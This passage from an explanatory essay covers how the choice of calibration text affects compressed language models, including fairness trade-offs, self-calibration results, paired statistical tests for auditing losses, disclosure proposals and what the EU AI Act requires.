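A developer who matches expected use will choose the first version, one who counts the groups equally will choose the second, and one who protects the worst-off group will choose the third. All three developers agree on every measurement. The third version isn't obviously the fairest, since compared with the second, the larger group loses four points and the smaller group gains only two.

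A case from speech recognition shows the same conflict. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) compares each ethnic group's word error rate before and after pruning. At the lightest level of pruning, the overall error rate fell by 2% relative to the original model, but the rate for Black speakers rose by 3%, so whether pruning improved the model depends on whether it is judged by the average or by the group that lost most. At the three heavier levels, Native Hawaiian speakers had the largest relative increase, so a developer who wanted to protect the worst-hit group would first have to decide how much to prune. The study measured the effects of pruning itself, not of the choice of calibration text.

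Researchers call the worst-group approach minimax fairness or, in one training method, GroupDRO. Someone still has to define the groups. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) applies this approach to system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model. It treats people with little medical or financial knowledge as the clearest fairness concern and uses differences in language and phrasing mainly to test robustness.

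Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, avoid naming groups by guarding against changes in the activations themselves. After ordinary quantization, their method adjusts the rounded weights to minimise

error on the sample + α × (largest error in any one direction)

The second term allows larger changes in directions that were weak in the calibration sample, because the sample can fail to reveal errors there. On Llama-3.2-3B quantized to three bits with GPTQ, this raised average accuracy from 55.8% to 60.2%. At four bits, the gains across eight comparisons were between 0.1 and 0.9 points.

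More text from the same source was not enough. Zhao and colleagues adjusted a four-bit model to reduce only the error on a sample of 16 to 256 passages. Perplexity rose by orders of magnitude, even as the error on larger samples fell further. But their own method doesn't remove the choice of reference data. As they note, robust methods protect only against the set of changes somebody has specified. The developer still has to set α and decide how much extra change to allow in weak directions. Zhao and colleagues tuned their settings on 64 passages from the Pile.

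### Letting the model write its own text

Self-calibration, which uses text sampled from the model as reference data, seems neutral because nobody has to pick a corpus. Williams and colleagues proposed it for models whose training data is secret. A language model learns to imitate its training text, so its samples should resemble that text more closely than an outside corpus does.

The model starts with only the marker that opens a document. The software repeatedly draws the next token from the model's own probabilities until the model ends the text or reaches the maximum length. It joins short texts to fill 2,048 tokens. A token's probability is proportional to exp(u/t), where u is the model's raw score for the token and t is a setting called the temperature. Raising t makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Williams and colleagues changed t gradually over the first tokens in some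 tests, but kept it at 1 in the main comparison.

They compared self-generated text with two real corpora, C4 and WikiText, and two synthetic ones. One synthetic set consisted of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The other, Cosmopedia, contains textbooks, blog posts and stories written by the larger model Mixtral 8x7B. They drew five samples of 128 passages from each source and compressed five models with AWQ and GPTQ at four bits, and with SparseGPT and Wanda at 50% sparsity. These are the average scores on ten tasks with SparseGPT, in per cent:

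| Calibration text | Gemma 2B | Phi-2 | OPT 6.7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.7 | 65.8 | 57.4 | 67.4 | 67.8 |
| C4 | 49.7 | 54.3 | 52.8 | 57.3 | 54.8 |
| WikiText | 48.3 | 53.3 | 51.6 | 55.5 | 52.6 |
| Cosmopedia | 47.7 | 52.3 | 50.9 | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| Random tokens | 43.4 | 50.1 | 47.7 | 53.0 | 47.3 |
| Self-generated | 50.8 | 56.4 | 52.7 | 56.8 | 53.8 |

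Self-generated text came first or second for every model. Across all four methods, it matched or beat both synthetic sets in 17 of 20 cases. The three exceptions were four-bit versions of Mistral and Llama. With GPTQ on Mistral, random tokens scored 66.0% and self-generated text 65.9%. The difference is negligible, but it contradicts Williams and colleagues' statement that random tokens always did worst. It is also further evidence that poor calibration data does little harm to four-bit quantization on tests of this kind.

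Phi-2, which was trained partly on synthetic text, gained the most from using self-generated text instead of C4, as the reasoning behind the method would predict. One of its samples opens with a Python function for a word problem about collecting leaves. Its perplexity was 2.4 on its own text and 13.0 on C4. With SparseGPT, 16 self-generated passages gave Phi-2 a slightly better score than 128 passages of C4 (54.5% against 54.3%).

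Self-calibration still depends on human choices, because the developers' training decisions shape the text the model generates. A subject that was rare in training will probably be rare in that text. The self-generated samples were also less varied than C4 or WikiText in both vocabulary and phrasing. Williams and colleagues point out that any harmful text in the samples must reflect something already in the model. But calibration protects the weights a sample relies on, so harmful text could help preserve the weights that produce it.

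The starting token matters as well. Gemma, Mistral and Llama had learned several languages, so Williams and colleagues made the models' generated texts begin with a common English word. This suited their English-only tests, but it was also a choice about which language to protect. For factual editing, Kwon and colleagues got better results by starting from a random token than from the standard marker. Keeping the sampling temperature low throughout generation led to much worse scores after pruning, though the ordinary setting of 1 came within half a point of the best. For training sparse autoencoders, web text usually did at least as well as a model's own text.

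Xu and colleagues openly bring the developer's judgement back into the choice of data. In their method, IGSP, the model writes separate pools of general text, commonsense, code and maths. IGSP keeps passages whose perplexity falls within a range set for each pool, then favours those that repeat few phrases. After 60% pruning with SparseGPT, LLaMA-3.1-8B kept 57.1% of its performance, compared with 46.7% for ordinary self-calibration. Removing the four categories lowered the figure to 44.8%, a bigger drop than removing either the perplexity ranges or the repetition check. Most of the improvement therefore depended on a list of skills drawn up by people.

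## How should the choice be audited?

An audit should name the calibration text, compare the compressed model with the original on the same test items, and check the losses against limits the developer set beforehand. Researchers have tried nearly all the measurements described here, though seldom together. The disclosure list and the decision rules are proposals. EU law doesn't clearly require anyone to name the calibration text, and the relevant duties probably don't apply to most people who publish compressed copies of other people's models.

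### What to disclose

A name such as "C4" isn't enough to reproduce a sample. The record should give:

- the corpus, its version, and the part of it that supplied the passages
- the number of passages, their length in tokens, and the random seed used to draw them
- the share of tokens in each language and subject
- the chat template, if any (the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply)
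- who chose the text, and for what use

For many published models, an accurate entry would read something like "128 passages of 2,048 tokens from English C4, seed 0, no chat template; software default, no particular use in mind". A company that calibrates on private chat logs could publish the same kind of entry without releasing the logs.

The exact part of the corpus used for calibration matters because it can overlap with the test data. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) calibrated four methods on the training portion of WikiText-2, which also supplied two of the five test collections. A reader told only that the calibration text was "WikiText" could not have spotted this overlap. Because of it, Felicio repeated the comparison with C4 as the calibration text, and the result held.

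None of the studies described here tested whether disclosure leads people to choose better text. Disclosure does let outsiders check the choice, as Borgersen and Goodwin did with the document that Kealty made public.

### Comparing answers in pairs

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that a compressed model can keep its accuracy while many answers change from right to wrong and about as many from wrong to right. They proposed counting these flips.

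Suppose that the original and compressed models answer the same 1,000 prompts. The compressed model loses 30 answers that the original got right and gains 10 that the original got wrong. Accuracy falls by 2 points, and 4% of the items change. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 40 items that changed:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10

If compression had made the model neither better nor worse, each change would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain. A split at least this uneven would then occur about 0.2% of the time (p ≈ 0.002).

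An analyst who ignored the pairing would probably miss the loss. If accuracy fell from 70% to 68% between two independent sets of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.1 points, so the fall could easily be chance. Pairing the answers reduces the standard error to about 0.6 points.

Suppose a small language group has only 100 prompts and suffers damage at the same rate. The expected result is three answers lost and one gained, which gives a statistic of 1 and a p-value of about 0.32. Even if all four changes were losses, an exact one-sided test would give p = 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

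Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, give a formula for the chance of detecting a loss with a one-sided test at the 5% level:

chance of detection ≈ 1 − Φ(1.645 − δ√(N/f))

Here δ is the true fall in accuracy, N is the number of prompts, f is the share of items that flip, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, δ is 0.02 and f is 0.04. The chance of detection is about 94% with 1,000 prompts and 26% with 100. The formula overstates this chance when flips are this rare, and the exact test gives only about 8% for 100 prompts. Reaching 80% would take roughly 620 prompts by the formula and somewhat more with the exact test.

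An audit with 1,000 English prompts and 100 in each of ten other languages would therefore tend to find damage in English and miss the same damage elsewhere. Pooling the ten languages would give 1,000 prompts, but would show only their average loss. Testing each one separately at the 5% level gives about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Kübler and colleagues' "max drop" test controls false alarms by taking the group with the strongest sign of loss and simulating how strong that sign would be by chance, but it can't make up for having too few prompts.

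Finding no flips in a small group is also weak reassurance. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of a compact decision model, reports flip rates with Wilson intervals, a standard way to express uncertainty in a proportion. By that method, zero flips in 100 items is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

### How many answers change anyway

Some answers change even if nobody compresses the model. Computers round numbers as they add them, so a different order of addition can give a slightly different result, and a near-tie between two words can then go the other way. Kübler and colleagues measured this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 25,282 test items, counting an item as a flip if it went from right to wrong or the reverse:

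| What changed | Items that flipped | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the same command again) | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| The type of processor | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| Weights and activations stored in eight bits | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| Attention cache and attention arithmetic in eight bits | 9.0% | −0.79 |
| Weights stored in four bits | 12.6% | −1.73 |

Only the last two rows show a statistically significant loss. The two eight-bit versions flipped almost equally often, but only one got worse. Kübler and colleagues conclude that auditors should look at the balance of losses and gains instead of the number of flips.

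That is right for judging whether a model is worse. The number of flips still matters to someone who has already tested the original and needs the compressed model to behave the same way. An audit should report both, along with the flip rate from a rerun of the original. In the worked example, noise could account for much of the 4%, but it wouldn't produce three losses for every gain.

### Isolating the effect of the text

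A paired test can show that a compressed model got worse, but finding out whether the text was responsible takes further controls:

| Control | Explanation it rules out | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Give every version the same items and prompts | Some versions faced harder questions | Kübler and colleagues; Ye and colleagues |
| Run the original model again | The flips are numerical noise | Kübler and colleagues; *Sirius-Tiamat* |
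| Draw several samples from one corpus | One sample was lucky or unlucky | Ye and colleagues; Williams and Aletras |
| Change the corpus and keep the method fixed | The method caused the difference | Ye and colleagues; Chimoto and colleagues |
| Add a second general corpus | Any change of text would have helped | Ye and colleagues |
| Include a version made without calibration text | The low bit width explains the whole loss | Ye and colleagues; Chimoto and colleagues |
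| Write general text in the format of the task | The format helped, not the subject | Proposal |

The comparison with a calibration-free version is the easiest to misread. If GPTQ does worse than plain rounding at the same number of bits, as it did in nine languages after calibration on English, bit width can't be the whole explanation. But GPTQ also adjusts the weights differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the calibration text. Isolating that effect requires running GPTQ on different corpora with everything else held fixed.

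Ye and colleagues' finance study comes closest to a full audit, but it didn't test other languages or safety. Kadadekar tested refusals, truthfulness and bias, but didn't use prompts in other languages or vary the calibration text. An audit of a general assistant would need to combine the two designs and report results separately for each language, subject and safety behaviour.

### Setting limits before testing

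Developers should write down the largest loss they would accept for each group before they see any results. Otherwise they can too easily decide afterwards that the loss didn't matter. Kadadekar's study, for example, uses the two-point limit for quality and the ten-point limit for refusals described earlier, and also flags any version for which two ways of counting refusals differ by 20 points or more. These cut-offs suited one study, and a medical service might want much stricter ones.

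Whether a loss is statistically significant doesn't settle whether it is acceptable. A sensible rule is to accept a version only if the whole range of plausible losses lies below the limit. In the worked example, the 95% interval for the loss is about 0.8 to 3.2 points with 1,000 prompts. With 100 prompts, it runs from a gain of about 2 points to a loss of about 6. If the limit were 4 points, the group with 1,000 prompts would pass and the group with 100 would not, although both lost 2 points. The developer would then have to collect more prompts in the smaller language before release. This puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, who can reduce it, rather than on the speakers of that language.

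If a group fails because the damage is large, the developer can recalibrate with text that covers that group, use more bits or prune less. The next test should include new items, because a developer who tries ten calibration samples and keeps the one with the best score has partly selected for luck, even if no test item was in the calibration text.

### Adapting the tests to other methods

The same comparisons work for editing, unlearning, steering and SAEs, but each case requires holding something different constant. Researchers have tried many of these comparisons separately, but the full table is a proposal.

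| Method | What to disclose | What to compare with the unaltered model | What to swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual editing | The text behind C, and the number of edits | Related facts, maths, code and safety | The text behind C, at equal edit success |
| Unlearning | The forget and retain sets | The forget set, the same topic and distant topics, as Su and colleagues did | The retain set, at equal forgetting |
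| Steering | The example pairs, and the balance of answer letters | Each test question, including harmless requests | The pairs, at equal average effect |
| Sparse autoencoder | The training text, its length and the seed | Concepts that the model demonstrably uses | The text, with several seeds for each |

Comparing edits or steering vectors at the same intended effect keeps a weak one from being mistaken for a safe one. An audit of an SAE should check which known concepts its latents miss.

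### Cost

Compressing a model several times usually takes little work compared with testing each version properly. Three samples from each of three corpora, plus one calibration-free version, make ten compressed models. Testing each of these once and the original twice takes twelve rounds.

To shorten each round, Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard general exam, with some randomness in its answers. The result never changed on 5,604 questions. Removing those questions nearly halved the test and still kept 86% of the flips caused by four-bit weights. Because of the ten preliminary runs, the method saves work overall only when more than 20 versions are tested.

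The shortcut would be risky for safety tests. It would delete any harmful request that a model refuses ten times out of ten, but auditors need to know whether such firm refusals survive compression.

Kadadekar tested a simple screen based on changes in the opening and length of a model's refusals. Of 45 compressed versions, the screen put 23 in a low-risk group and sent all ten of the worrying ones for full safety testing. Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same 45 versions and warns that it needs recalibrating for other set-ups. The compressed model must still respond to the harmful prompts, so the screen mainly saves the work of judging the responses.

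Many languages lack good test questions, but an auditor can still compare the original and compressed models' predictions on ordinary text. Felicio recommends total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If the original model gives two words 60% and 40% and the compressed model gives them 50% each, the total variation is 0.1. Across 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models, the average total variation was close to the share of tokens on which the model's top choice changed. The median ratio between the two was 1.05.

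Reports give the Kullback–Leibler divergence more often than total variation, though it is harder to compare between models and texts. In Felicio's comparisons across different models and texts, the compressor that changed more decisions scored better 11% of the time under Kullback–Leibler divergence and 1% of the time under total variation.

A hundred documents contain many thousands of tokens, so this check could help most with small languages. The check can't show whether the changed words made the answers worse. Also, Felicio's only non-English text was machine-translated Portuguese.

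### Leaks from the test

Calibration text that contains test items can make a compressed model look better than it is. Removing exact duplicates, as Ye and colleagues did, is the minimum, since it misses reworded or translated questions. It also misses passages written from the test questions, like those in the truthfulness study described earlier.

Calibration examples from the same benchmarks as the tests, as in FinMix, still give a milder advantage because they resemble the test items in style. To estimate how a model will do in real use, an auditor should include at least one test from a source not used in the calibration text.

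### People who publish compressed files

The people best placed to disclose the calibration text are often volunteers. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) describes how llama.cpp's formats developed through GitHub discussions, code contributions and third-party conversions. Advice on which format to use has come mostly from anecdotes and perplexity scores.

Kurt compressed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 13 of these formats, tested each against the original and published the files. The smallest, at about three bits, lowered the average score by 4.0 points. The GSM8K maths score fell by 9.3 points and the HellaSwag score by only 0.6, so the average was a poor guide to either. Kurt's command for making the files uses no importance matrix, so they could serve as calibration-free baselines for this model.

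Volunteers can't be expected to run twelve rounds of tests, but they can name the calibration text in a minute. GGUF files hold metadata alongside the weights, so the name can stay with the model when other people copy it. Hosting sites could also add a field for it to their upload forms, which would probably achieve more than asking each publisher separately.

### What current rules require

In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, the summaries that many developers now publish with their models. Their template has headings for intended use, training data, evaluation data and results by group, but none for calibration data, though some publishers add it.

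The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them. In its guidelines on these duties, the European Commission (2025) mentions quantisation as one way a provider may develop a model. A compressed version from the original provider counts as the same model, so the provider must keep its documentation up to date when it releases one.

Other people who modify a model become providers only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Compression uses far less than that, because methods such as GPTQ need hours of processor time while training needs years. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The Commission's guidelines are not legally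 binding, and only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

Compute is a poor measure of how much compression can change a model. Removing a quarter of a model's experts takes very little compute, but it wiped out coding ability in some of the tests described earlier, which could reasonably count as a significant change in capabilities. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) also say that the threshold may miss modifications that take little compute but have large effects on behaviour or risk. They write as compliance professionals, and their examples don't include pruning or quantization.

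Even a modifier who became a provider might not have to name the calibration text. The duties would cover only the modification, and the required public summary of training content would be limited to "the data used as part of the modification". A strict reader could take that phrase to include calibration text, but the FAQ refers to "new training data". Providers who release a model under a free licence and don't charge for it are exempt from the technical documentation unless the model poses systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary. Many volunteers may fall outside these duties because the Act defines supplying a model on the market as a commercial activity.

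The model documentation form in the EU's voluntary code of practice has the same gap. IBF Solutions' copy, *Model Documentation Form*, has a field for the publicly available versions of a model. Dastra's copy has fields for the origin and selection of the data used for training, testing and validation, but calibration text doesn't clearly belong to any of those categories.

The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Many high-risk systems, such as some used in law enforcement, will have to meet separate requirements on risk management and data governance from 2 December 2027, according to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A company that builds such a system on a compressed model would have good reason to ask its supplier which text was used for calibration.

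Endal and colleagues suggest that cautious businesses document every modification, even where the law may not require it. For a compressed model, that record should include the calibration text.
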